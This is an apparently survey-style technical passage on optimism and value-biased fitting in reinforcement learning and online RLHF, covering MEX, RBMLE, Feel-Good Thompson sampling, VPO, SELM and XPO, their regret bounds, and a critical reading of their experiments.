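Counting transitions is hopeless when a system has too many states to visit, so learners in large problems use a neural network or another parametric function. *Maximize to Explore* (MEX) extends value-biased fitting to this setting. The learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Before episode $k$ it chooses

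$$f_k\in\arg\max_f\big\{J^*(f)-\eta\,\ell_k(f)\big\},$$

where $\ell_k$ is the total loss on the data so far, and then normally follows the optimal policy for $f_k$.

In the model-based version, $f$ is a set of transition probabilities and $\ell_k$ is the negative log-likelihood. Dividing the objective by $\eta$ gives RBMLE with bias weight

$$\alpha=\frac1\eta.$$

In the model-free version, $f$ estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. The loss is the squared Bellman error, which compares this estimate with the immediate reward plus the estimate for the best action in the next state. Treating these errors as Gaussian with unit variance would give $\alpha=1/(2\eta)$, but this is only an analogy because changing $f$ changes both the prediction and its target.

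Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the planned number of episodes, so $\alpha$ is constant within a run but grows like $\sqrt K$ across runs of different lengths. As $\eta$ tends to infinity, $\alpha$ tends to zero and the method becomes certainty equivalence.

### How optimism pays for estimation error

Write $p$ for the true model and $\pi_k$ for the optimal policy of $f_k$. The regret of one episode is

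$$J^*(p)-J(p,\pi_k)=\underbrace{J^*(p)-J^*(f_k)}_{\text{shortfall}}+\underbrace{J^*(f_k)-J(p,\pi_k)}_{\text{overestimate}}.$$

The shortfall is positive if the chosen model isn't optimistic enough. The overestimate is the difference between the reward $f_k$ predicts for its own policy and the reward that policy earns.

Since $f_k$ maximizes the objective, the true model cannot score higher, which gives

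$$J^*(p)-J^*(f_k)\le\frac{\ell_k(p)-\ell_k(f_k)}{\alpha}.$$

Let $E_k$ be the accumulated squared error of $f_k$ under the policies that collected the data. A model with a large $E_k$ should fit the data worse than the true model, apart from chance. With high probability, and ignoring constant factors, the true model's loss exceeds that of $f_k$ by at most $C-E_k$, where $C=H\log(HK/\delta)+\log M$, $M$ is the number of candidate models and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The shortfall is therefore at most $(C-E_k)/\alpha$. This bound is negative when $E_k$ exceeds $C$, so a badly fitting model can be selected only if its optimal value is higher than the true one.

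The overestimates are harder to control, because a model that fits the old data may still be wrong about what its new policy will encounter. Liu and colleagues limit them with the generalized eluder coefficient $d$, which Han Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2022. It measures how far good predictions on past data can fail to carry over to the next policy. With separate arms, data on nine arms reveal nothing about the tenth, so the coefficient grows with the number of arms. If all arms share a few features, each pull is informative about many of them and the coefficient stays small. By its definition, and leaving out smaller terms,

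$$\sum_k\big(J^*(f_k)-J(p,\pi_k)\big)\le\frac1\alpha\sum_kE_k+\frac{\alpha d}4.$$

Adding the bound on the shortfalls cancels every $E_k$:

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\frac{CK}{\alpha}+\frac{\alpha d}{4}.$$

Prediction errors can make a policy perform worse than its model predicted, but a model with large errors on past data was chosen only because of its extra value, and that value offsets the loss in the sum. A small weight makes the first term large, and a large weight makes the second term large. With $\alpha=\sqrt{CK/d}$, regret is of order $\sqrt{dCK}$. Later work on preference data reuses this argument, which is also a finite-time counterpart of Kumar and Becker's proof. In their proof, the growing weight removes the shortfall and closed-loop identification removes the overestimate.

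$C$ is about 159 and $\alpha$ is about 282 for a million candidate models, 10,000 episodes of 10 steps, $\delta=0.05$ and $d=20$. The two terms then add up to about 7,000, compared with a largest possible regret of 100,000. Unlike the logarithmic bound, this one does not depend on the gap between policies.

The theorem assumes that the true model is among the candidates and that $d$ is small. Liu and colleagues bound $d$ for several classes with linear or low-rank structure, but not for the neural networks in their experiments. For some classes, the guarantee relies on some forced exploration as well as on optimism. The learner must take a uniformly random action at one step when collecting data, which multiplies the bound on $d$ by the number of actions. Regret then includes only the reward lost by the policy $\pi_k$, not the reward lost to these random actions.

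### Confidence sets and biased posteriors

Optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, which two groups analysed in 2022, chooses the most optimistic model in a confidence set with margin $b$. The same proof works more easily here. If the set contains the true model, the shortfall is never positive, and $E_k$ stays below a multiple of $b$ because the chosen model is in the set. Regret again grows like $\sqrt K$.

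The two methods can nevertheless choose very different models. In the example above, a suitable margin would be around 159. MEX could choose a model whose log-likelihood is as much as 2,820 below the best, because values range from 0 to 10 and each unit of value offsets 282 units of log-likelihood. For a gap that large, the chosen model's value would have to be close to 10 and the maximum likelihood estimate's value close to 0.

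Feel-Good Thompson sampling adds the value term to a posterior distribution. Ordinary Thompson sampling draws a model with probability proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, and then acts on it. Tong Zhang showed in 2022 that this can explore too little in unfavourable cases, and proposed favouring models with high reward more strongly. In its simplest form, the probability of drawing $f$ is proportional to

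$$\text{prior}(f)\times L(f)\times e^{\alpha J^*(f)}.$$

With a uniform prior, the logarithm of the Feel-Good Thompson sampling posterior is the RBMLE objective plus a constant. RBMLE picks the most probable model under this posterior, while Feel-Good Thompson sampling draws a model from it at random.

The random draw helps in the two-arm problem where one early failure on arm 2 made a certainty-equivalent learner abandon that arm. With equal prior probabilities, ordinary Thompson sampling draws the true model 22% of the time after that failure. Adding a value term with $\alpha=4$ raises this to 49%. RBMLE with the same constant weight stays on arm 1. Sampling therefore keeps the learner from getting stuck on arm 1, even without a growing weight. But drawing from a posterior over neural networks is difficult, and Liu and colleagues present MEX partly as a way to avoid doing so.

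### Two claimed differences

According to *Maximize to Explore*, Kumar and Becker's algorithm estimates the model and optimizes the policy separately, whereas MEX does both in a single objective. The formulas do not bear this out. The 1982 estimator, as Mete and colleagues restate it, already contains a maximum over policies within $J^*$, which gives

$$\max_\theta\big\{\log L(\theta)+\alpha J^*(\theta)\big\}=\max_{\theta,\pi}\big\{\log L(\theta)+\alpha J(\theta,\pi)\big\}.$$

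Liu and colleagues rewrite MEX as a joint maximization of the same kind. Given the same data, models, weight and measure of value, the two methods select the same model and policy, except when there are ties. Both follow the policy that is optimal for the chosen model. The criticism that estimation is done separately applies to certainty equivalence, where the attainable reward does not influence the estimate.

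As Liu and colleagues note, Kumar and Becker proved only a long-run result. MEX adds a finite-time bound for general classes of functions, allows losses other than the likelihood, and has versions that work with deep networks.

Their other claim, that a coefficient fixed in advance is not a Lagrange multiplier, correctly distinguishes MEX from optimism over a confidence set, but not from RBMLE, since Kumar and Becker also fixed the sequence $\alpha(t)$ in advance.

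A Lagrangian does lead to model-free MEX if one starts from a different constraint. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens*, maximize the estimated value at the start of an episode subject to the Bellman equation, which requires the error $e$ to be zero for every state and action. They give each of these constraints a multiplier $\lambda$ and add a penalty on large multipliers, with a fixed strength $\rho$. Minimizing over $\lambda$ gives

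$$\min_\lambda\Big\{\lambda e+\frac\rho2\lambda^2\Big\}=-\frac{e^2}{2\rho}.$$

The multipliers disappear, leaving the value minus a fixed multiple of the squared Bellman errors. With MEX's correction for random transitions, this is the MEX objective. The coefficient is constant because $\rho$ is constant, so the derivation is compatible with what Liu and colleagues say about confidence sets.

### Experiments with sparse rewards

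In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested MEX on simulated walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the sparse-reward tasks, a robot earned a reward only when it reached a target speed or position, so a learner that never reached the target had no reward to learn from. The target speed was 3 in the model-free tests and 1 or 1.5 in the model-based ones. Every result was an average over five random seeds.

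The model-free version of MEX added a value term to TD3, a standard algorithm of the time. TD3 failed on many of the sparse-reward tasks, where MEX did much better, and MEX also learned faster and reached higher returns on the ordinary tasks. The model-based version added the term to MBPO, which trains its policy on data simulated by a learned model. This version beat MBPO consistently on the sparse-reward tasks and needed less data on the harder ordinary ones. Plots in a presentation by Liu and colleagues show that the model-based runs on the ordinary tasks were short, between 80,000 and 300,000 steps.

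The algorithms in these tests differed from the one in the theorem. In the model-free version, the plain value term risked making training unstable, so Liu and colleagues subtracted the estimated value of random actions. They borrowed this technique from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that uses such a difference to lower value estimates. Yang and colleagues argue that such changes make it hard to isolate MEX's own benefit. They trace the problem to the objective, which has a second maximization over actions inside the fit. Their alternative optimizes the policy and the value estimate together and has regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes in linear problems, but they report no experiments.

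The model-based comparison is cleaner because the extra value gradient was the only change to MBPO, but the gradient's weight did not follow the theory. The implementation averaged the log-likelihood over the stored data and gave the value term a coefficient of 0.001 in most tasks. With $n$ stored transitions, this corresponds roughly to $\alpha=0.001n$, or 100 after 100,000 steps. The conversion is approximate because the implementation also rescaled the value gradient in each batch. A weight that grows in proportion to the data violates Kumar and Becker's condition that $\alpha(t)/t$ tend to zero, though this may have done little harm with such a small coefficient and short runs. The experiments are evidence that some value bias helps when rewards are rare, but they do not test the $\sqrt K$ schedule.

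### Several players

A Markov game is a Markov decision process in which several players act at once and each has its own reward. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The version of MEX for two players with opposed interests fits a separate model for each player. One player's fit uses the value of the game at equilibrium, so evaluating each candidate model requires solving a game. The regret bound covers only that player.

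Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, treat the players alike. Their algorithm, VMG, computes an equilibrium $\pi_t$ of the current model and then fits a new model by

$$\min_f\Big\{-\log L(f)-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{\pi^i}J_i\big(f,\pi^i,\pi_t^{-i}\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $J_i$ is player $i$'s reward when it follows $\pi^i and the other players keep to $\pi_t$. The value term favours models in which individual players could do well by leaving the current equilibrium. The learner then records one episode in which everyone follows $\pi_t$ and one for each player's best deviation under the new model, for a total of $N+1$ episodes per round.

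With more than two players, or when players' interests are not directly opposed, computing a Nash equilibrium is generally intractable. VMG instead computes a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that no player would gain by abandoning in advance. If the transition probabilities are a mixture of $d$ known components, regret over $T$ rounds is of order $d\sqrt{H^3T}$, up to logarithmic factors, with $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt{T/H}$. Yang and colleagues, whose paper is purely theoretical, describe this as the first near-optimal bound for such games without explicit measures of uncertainty.

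Best responses are also easier to compute than equilibria. In single-step games with a KL penalty, the value of a best response has a closed form, similar to the $\beta\log Z$ expression for the KL-regularized value, so fitting the model does not require a nested search.

With a single player, VMG reduces to the MEX objective. Adding a dummy opponent who has only one action and the opposite reward gives a different value term,

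$$J^*(f)-J(f,\pi_t),$$

which is the regret of the current policy if $f$ were true. Suppose the learner in the two-arm problem currently plays arm 1. The ordinary value term favours the inflated model (0.9, 0.8) over the true model (0.5, 0.8). The new term gives the inflated model nothing, because arm 1 is already the best choice there, and gives the true model 0.3. It therefore directs the learner to arm 2. It also stays the same if a model raises the reward of every action equally, whereas $J^*$ alone would increase.

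## Online RLHF: fitting rewards with a bonus for high value

In RLHF, the value term must ignore the overall level of the reward, because people's comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. In games, ignoring it is convenient but not required. In May 2024 three groups added a value bonus to preference fitting within days of one another. Cen and colleagues, who credit Kumar and Becker, called their method value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO; Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) arrived at nearly the same objective in different ways.

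### A reward with no fixed level

Adding a function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone to a reward $r$ changes neither the likelihood of the comparisons nor the optimal policy, but it changes the optimal value:

$$J^*(r+c)=J^*(r)+\mathbb E[c(x)].$$

In RLHF, adding a constant $c$ to every reward lowers $\ell(r,\mathcal D)-\alpha J^*(r)$ by $\alpha c$. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, the objective has no minimum. Kumar and Becker did not face this problem because their controller knew the reward for each state and action.

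Cen and colleagues therefore pick a calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ in advance and consider only rewards that satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}[r(x,y)]=0.$$

Adding a suitable constant makes any reward function meet this condition without changing the preferences it predicts, so the condition doesn't rule out any hypothesis about people's judgements. It fixes only the average level of the reward over all prompts. A shift that raises the rewards for some prompts and lowers them for others can still satisfy the condition, but the changes then average to zero and leave $J^*$ unchanged. With the level fixed, $J^*(r)$ measures how far the best policy's average reward could exceed the calibration policy's, after subtracting the KL penalty.

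### From a value term to a policy term

Computing $J^*$ seems to require finding the best policy for every candidate reward. The identity on which DPO rests avoids this. For every response $y$,

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log Z(r,x).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $y$. That one fact carries the derivation:

$$\begin{aligned}
J^*(r)&=\mathbb E_x\big[\beta\log Z(r,x)\big]\\
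&=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]\\
&=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the known formula for the optimal value. The second uses the identity, because a quantity that is the same for every response has the same average under any distribution of responses, including the calibration policy. The reward drops out in the last line because its average under the calibration policy is zero.

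As a check, take two responses that are equally likely under both the reference and the calibration policy, with rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, and let $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.99995. The policy's expected reward minus the KL penalty is 0.43, which matches the value from the last line.

Cen and colleagues then replace reward differences with log-ratios, as DPO does, and obtain

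$$\min_\pi\Big\{\text{DPO loss}(\pi)+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

The $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ part is missing because it does not depend on $\pi$. The calibration condition is also missing, because every policy is optimal for some reward that meets it. In practice, one samples calibration responses and adds their log-probabilities to the loss.

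The bonus for high value becomes a penalty on the probability of the calibration responses. These responses have an average reward of zero, so a high $J^*$ means that some other response is much better, and the optimal policy for such a reward shifts probability away from them. Up to a constant, the added term equals $-\alpha\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ from $\pi$, so minimizing it pushes the two policies apart.

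### VPO's regret bound

Each round of online VPO adds a comparison between two responses from the current policy, and the learner then refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. Cen and colleagues analyse the case in which the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features and the parameter vectors have length at most $C$. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors,

$$\text{regret}(T)\;\lesssim\;e^{\,2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T},\qquad \kappa=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi_{\text{cal}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

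The bias weight is of order $e^{-(2C+C/\beta)}\sqrt{T/(\kappa d\log T)}$, where $\kappa=1$ if the calibration policy is the reference policy. The proof follows the regret argument for Maximize to Explore, and the regret's $\sqrt T$ growth matches that of UCB in contextual bandits with numerical rewards.

Learning from preferences adds two steps to that argument, and each contributes an exponential factor. The factor $e^{2C}$ comes from converting errors in predicted preferences into errors in reward differences. When one response is far better than the other, it wins nearly every time, so raising its reward further barely changes its probability of winning. A tiny error in the predicted probability can then correspond to a large error in the reward difference.

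The factor $e^{C/\beta}$ comes from how VPO gathers its data. Regret depends on the reward gap between the policy's responses and the calibration responses, but VPO collects comparisons only between pairs of responses from the current policy. That policy may produce a given response up to $e^{2C/\beta}$ times less often than the reference policy, and the bound contains the square root of this ratio.

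These factors make the bound too loose to be of much practical use. With $C=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, their product is $e^{12}$, or about 163,000. All rewards then lie within 1 of zero, so no two differ by more than 2, but the bound on the average loss per round drops below 2 only after about $7d$ billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten features and a million rounds, the prescribed weight is only about 0.0005, which is close to no optimism.

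### When ordinary sampling is not enough

A KL-regularized policy is random, so it explores somewhat even without a bonus. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration and prove that it can be extremely slow. Their example has one prompt and two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward ½. The reference policy gives A a probability of only $\varepsilon=e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. The learner runs online DPO with two candidate policies, the reference and the optimal one.

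It starts from the reference policy and almost always samples B twice. A comparison of B with itself contributes $\log2$ to the DPO loss whatever the policy is, so the loss gives no reason to leave the reference policy, and the next round is the same. The chance of avoiding A throughout $T$ rounds is at least $(1-2\varepsilon)^T$. For

$$T\le\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

this is at least about 37%, and in that event every policy so far falls short of the optimal value by at least ⅛. With $\beta=0.01$ the limit is about 134,000 rounds, and halving $\beta$ raises it to 36 billion.

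The proof assumes that the learner keeps the reference policy when the two candidates tie. This is reasonable for language models because the DPO loss has zero gradient on a pair of identical responses. Offline DPO fails on the same example.

### XPO and SELM

XPO changes both the loss and the sampling. In round $i$ it compares one response from the current policy with one response $\tilde y_i$ from the reference policy. After $t$ rounds it solves

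$$\min_\pi\Big\{\text{DPO loss}(\pi)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\Big\}.$$

The reference policy thus serves as the calibration policy, and the same samples are used for both the data and the bonus. Because the sum gains a term in every round, the equivalent bias weight is $\alpha=\gamma t/\beta$. The theorem sets $\gamma$ proportional to $\beta/\sqrt T$, so $\alpha$ grows linearly in $t$ and reaches order $\sqrt T$ by the end of the run.

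In the two-response example, the bonus works immediately. Suppose the first comparison is B against B and $\beta=0.01$. The two candidate policies have the same DPO loss, but the log-probability of B is practically zero under the reference policy and −37.5 under the optimal one. Any positive $\gamma$ breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy. That policy then produces A, so the comparisons start to be informative.

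Drawing one response from the reference policy also removes the factor $e^{C/\beta}$, since the data now measure the very gap on which regret depends. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can make exploration fail when $\beta$ is small. For the best policy found in $T$ rounds, they bound the shortfall from the optimal value, up to logarithmic factors in $T$, by

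$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}}.$$

Here $R$ bounds the total reward, $V$ bounds $\beta\lvert\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\rvert$, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the smallest factor for which a single distribution of responses can cover all the candidates, meaning that no candidate produces any response more than $C_{\text{cov}}$ times as often as that distribution does. In the two-response example, an even split achieves a factor of 2, whereas the reference policy's factor is at least $1/\varepsilon$.

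Whether this avoids the exponential for a real language model depends on $C_{\text{cov}}$, which nobody has measured for one. If the set of policies is varied enough, $C_{\text{cov}}$ can be as large as $e^{V/\beta}$, which brings the exponential back. The result is still broader than VPO's, because it does not need linear rewards and also covers token-by-token generation and other sequential problems in which each action has a predictable effect.

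SELM looks for a reward model that fits the data and also gives at least one response a very high reward. Zhang and colleagues measure that reward relative to the average reward under the reference policy, which removes the ambiguity in the reward's level, as calibration does. Their training procedure divides an existing preference dataset into portions. For each prompt, the latest policy generates one new response, a small model ranks it against the two stored responses, and the best and worst of the three form the new pair. Because each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the bonus lowers the probability of that policy's responses.

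| | VPO | SELM | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that the bonus makes less likely | samples from a fixed calibration policy | samples from the previous round's policy | the reference response in each pair |
| Pair compared | two responses from the current policy | best and worst of one new and two stored responses | one response from the current policy, one from the reference |
| Guarantee | regret of order $\sqrt T$, linear rewards | regret of order $\sqrt T$, for a modified algorithm | shortfall of order $1/\sqrt T$, general policies |
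| Exponential factor | $e^{2C+C/\beta}$ | $e^{R'}$, with $R'$ a bound on $\lvert\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\rvert$ | $e^{2R}$, and possibly more through $C_{\text{cov}}$ |

Zhang and colleagues take their proof technique from XPO, and the algorithm they analyse is closer to XPO than to the one they tested. They assume a bound on the log-ratio without the factor $\beta$. For a fixed range of rewards, the log-ratios grow like $1/\beta$, so SELM's guarantee also gets exponentially worse as $\beta$ falls.

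### The 2024 experiments

Cen and colleagues first tried VPO on small simulated problems. In a bandit with ten responses, averaged over 50 runs, VPO with a well-chosen $\alpha$ had lower long-run regret than maximum likelihood but slightly higher regret in the first 100 rounds. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarize posts, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. The bonus made the win rate over the starting model fluctuate more during training, especially when $\alpha$ was larger. VPO eventually overtook online DPO, and in direct comparisons the larger of the two $\alpha$ values did better.

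The most comparable results come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a system's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The experiments by Cen and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both started from the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B-SFT and used the same 61,000 preference pairs and the same small ranking model for feedback. Cen and colleagues took their hyperparameters and their DPO figures from the SELM paper. The table gives length-controlled win rates, in per cent, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

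| Round | Iterative DPO | VPO | SELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 22.53 | 20.52 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 21.84 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 24.25 |

These figures don't show whether VPO or DPO is better. VPO's best length-controlled win rate is 0.34 points higher than DPO's best, but AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a simple win rate near 22% has a standard error of up to 1.5 points from the choice of prompts alone. In a round-by-round comparison, VPO leads after the first round and trails slightly after the other two. Without length control, DPO's best win rate is 19.88% and VPO's is 19.58%.

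SELM's two-point lead over DPO in the third round looks more substantial, but SELM and VPO differ by as much in that round, despite having nearly the same objective and similar training set-ups here. Starting from the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SELM reached 34.67, while DPO reached 33.91 in its second round and 33.17 in its third.

Xie and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, once with XPO and once with DPO. XPO scored 29.35 on AlpacaEval and DPO scored 27.33. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, XPO scored 27.2 and DPO scored 24.9. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed alone can move scores on either benchmark by three or four points. On grade-school mathematics, XPO scored 76.0, DPO 72.9 and the starting model 73.5.

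This experiment did not test the algorithm in the theorem. Both responses came from the current policy, a scheme that Xie and colleagues warn against. The bonus coefficient $\gamma$ was $10^{-5}$ in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. With $\beta=0.1$ and about 20,000 prompts per round, this gives bias weights of roughly 2, 1 and 0 if each round fits only its own data. The policy with the best scores came from the third round, which had no bonus, so any benefit from the bonus must have come through the responses and starting point that earlier rounds supplied.

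### Does the bonus reach rare responses?

An exploration bonus should direct the policy to responses about which the data provide little information. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) examines how bonuses in the reward fit can fail to do this. It proposes a formal test, stated in partial derivatives, of whether a bonus moves probability toward uncertain responses and not just toward those with high estimated rewards. The test requires no explicit measure of uncertainty.

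Differentiating VPO's value term shows why such a test is useful. For a single prompt, and with the calibration condition in force, the rate at which $J^*$ rises with the reward of response $y$ is

$$\pi_r(y)-\pi_{\text{cal}}(y).$$

The bonus therefore raises the reward of any response that the fitted policy already produces more often than the calibration policy does, and lowers the reward of the others. The data limit the effect of the bonus through the likelihood, but whether the bonus raises or lowers the reward of $y$ does not depend directly on the number of comparisons involving $y$.

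Suppose the calibration policy equals the reference policy, the data show that all the tested responses are equally good, and one untested response has a reference probability of 10%. Let $g$ be the amount by which its reward exceeds the others'. With $\beta=0.1$,

$$J^*=0.1\log\big(0.9+0.1e^{10g}\big)-0.1g.$$

This is 0 at $g=0$, 0.67 at $g=1$ and 0.09 at $g=-1$. If rewards can differ by at most 1, a learner that finds the global maximum sets $g=1$ and tries the untested response, as optimism requires. But $J^*$ rises as $g$ moves away from 0 in either direction, so if an early training step makes the response slightly less likely, the gradient of the bonus makes it even less likely, and the learner moves away from the one response it should test.

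The theorems for VPO and XPO assume that the learner finds the global optimum. Xie and colleagues note that the XPO objective is non-convex even for simple log-linear policies, and they expect it to become harder to optimize as $\beta$ shrinks. In their two-response example, while every reference sample is B, the slope of the bonus with respect to the log-odds of A is proportional to the current probability of A, which is about 4 in a million at $\beta=0.01$. An exact minimizer switches to the better policy after one round, but plain gradient descent on those log-odds would need a number of steps that grows like $e^{1/(8\beta)}$. The exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ therefore moves from the number of samples to the number of gradient steps. A neural network may do better, because learning about one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones.

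Zhang and colleagues argue that SELM explores selectively whereas DPO favours unfamiliar responses indiscriminately. Their supporting theorem concerns the policy that minimizes the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\rho/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ while paying a KL cost for leaving $\pi_\rho$, where $\pi_\rho$ is any policy the network can represent. They show that the SELM bonus lowers the probability of this policy's responses. Solving for it gives

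$$\pi_\rho\times\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\rho}=\pi_{\text{ref}},$$

whatever $\pi_\rho$ is. The theorem thus restates that the bonus lowers the probability of reference responses, and gives no evidence of selectivity.

Their measurements are also indirect. Responses sampled from SELM had higher implicit rewards than those from DPO on most test prompts. Since the implicit reward is a log-ratio to the reference policy, this mainly indicates that SELM had moved further from that policy. Increasing the bonus also shifted the responses toward higher scores from the ranking model. This is desirable, but it could happen without sampling any poorly tested responses.

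### Removing the exponential in the reward range

XPO's sampling scheme addresses the explicit dependence on $1/\beta$ but leaves the factor $e^{2R}$. Xie and colleagues called this factor an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and noted that every earlier guarantee contained it. It appears because large reward gaps are hard to estimate from comparisons. If the current response's reward is 10 units higher than the reference response's, the current response loses about once in 22,000 comparisons. If the gap is 12 units, it loses about once in 163,000, so telling the two gaps apart takes tens of thousands of comparisons.

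*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) shows that the $\exp(R_{\max})$ factor is avoidable. It first reduces VPO, SELM and XPO to a single objective, the log-likelihood plus $\alpha J^*$, whose bonus it describes as reward-based. It then proposes basing exploration on preferences instead. The probability that a response wins stays between 0 and 1 however large the rewards are, so a learner that explores on this scale doesn't need to resolve reward differences that have almost no effect on which response wins.

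### Explicit uncertainty bonuses

The older approach of measuring uncertainty and adding it to the estimate has meanwhile produced stronger bounds. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study online RLHF with KL divergence and a family of alternatives to it. Their first algorithm fits the reward by ordinary maximum likelihood, with no value term. It then measures the uncertainty of a possible comparison between $y_1$ and $y_2$ by

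$$U=\sup_{r_1,r_2}\frac{\Delta(x,y_1,y_2)}{\sqrt{\xi+\sum_i\Delta(x_i,y_{1,i},y_{2,i})^2}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the disagreement between two candidate reward functions about the difference in reward, $\xi$ is a small constant, and the sum runs over past comparisons. $U$ is large if two candidates that agree on the data can still disagree about the new pair. For linear rewards it reduces to the width that LinUCB uses, applied to the difference between the two responses' features. The learner adds a multiple of $U$, capped at 1 and averaged over the current policy's responses, to each estimated reward and adopts the optimal policy for the result.

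For the KL divergence and rewards between 0 and 1, regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d_E}{\beta}\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d_E$ is their eluder dimension, a measure of how often new comparisons can surprise a learner who has fitted the old ones. For linear rewards $d_E$ itself grows like $\log T$. The dependence on $1/\beta$ is linear, so at $\beta=0.01$ the bound contains a factor of 100, where VPO's with $C=1$ contains $e^{102}$.

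The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. A small error in the reward changes the optimal policy only slightly, and the value is flat near its maximum. If the estimate $r$ is at least the true reward $r^*$ for every response, the loss in value is at most $1/\beta$ times the average of $(r^*-r)^2$. These squared errors add up only to a logarithm, while VPO's proof obtains $\sqrt T$ because it sums the errors themselves.

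The learner must compute the supremum again in every round. This is difficult with a neural network, which led Cen and colleagues to build optimism into the fit. Wu and colleagues also consider it a practical obstacle. Their second algorithm drops the bonus, changes the sampling and gives each prompt its own weight in the likelihood. With the KL divergence, it sometimes draws both responses from the current policy, and sometimes draws one from a version tilted toward high estimated rewards and the other from a version tilted toward low ones. They prove that the gap from the optimal value shrinks like $1/T$, but only in the limit of many rounds.

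Wu and colleagues compared the two algorithms in simulations with ten responses, linear rewards in 25 dimensions and two alternatives to the KL divergence. The second algorithm did better than the one with the explicit bonus. Greedy sampling, which uses the estimated reward without any bonus, was competitive, which they attribute to the randomness of the regularized policy. Passive exploration failed in Xie and colleagues' example because the reference policy almost never produced the better response, and this is much less likely with only ten responses.

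## Offline RLHF: fitting rewards with a penalty on high value

### Planning against the worst plausible reward

In offline RLHF, if the fitted reward is too high for some unfamiliar kind of response, the policy learns to produce more of it, and no annotator compares the results. Theorists first guarded against this by evaluating each policy under a set of rewards. In 2021 Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun proposed a similar method for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards but does not know the transition probabilities. It keeps a confidence set of transition models, scores each policy by its value under the worst model in the set, and picks the policy with the highest score.

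Banghua Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to human preferences in 2023, for rewards that are linear in known features. The plausible parameter vectors then form an ellipsoid around the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, and the worst case has a formula. Let $v$ be the policy's average feature vector minus that of a reference. The lowest value over the ellipsoid is

$$\hat\theta^\top v-b\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v},$$

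where $b$ is the ellipsoid's radius and $\Sigma$ records how much the compared responses differ in each direction. This is the LinUCB score with the bonus turned into a penalty.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the restriction to linear rewards. Their set $\mathcal R(\mathcal D)$ contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a chosen margin of the maximum, and their algorithm returns

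$$\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R(\mathcal D)}\big\{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\text{ref}}[r]\big\}.$$

They subtract the average reward of a reference distribution because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, which is also why VPO needs a calibration policy. Their guarantee was the first for general reward functions, and it only requires the data to cover the policy that the learner wants to match.

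The inner minimum is hard to compute for a language model. The learner would have to train a reward network to be as unfavourable as possible to the current policy while still fitting the comparisons, and repeat this whenever the policy changed. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general. The margin is also a problem, because in the theory it depends on the complexity of the reward class, and for a large network the resulting margin is too big to be useful.

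### From a set to a penalty

One can avoid the set by penalizing a reward more the worse it fits the data. Tengyang Xie and colleagues had done this in 2021 for standard offline reinforcement learning, in a method called Bellman-consistent pessimism. For each policy, one version finds the lowest value estimate among those with small Bellman error. The other replaces the limit on Bellman error with a penalty, minimizing the policy's estimated value plus a multiple of the squared Bellman error.

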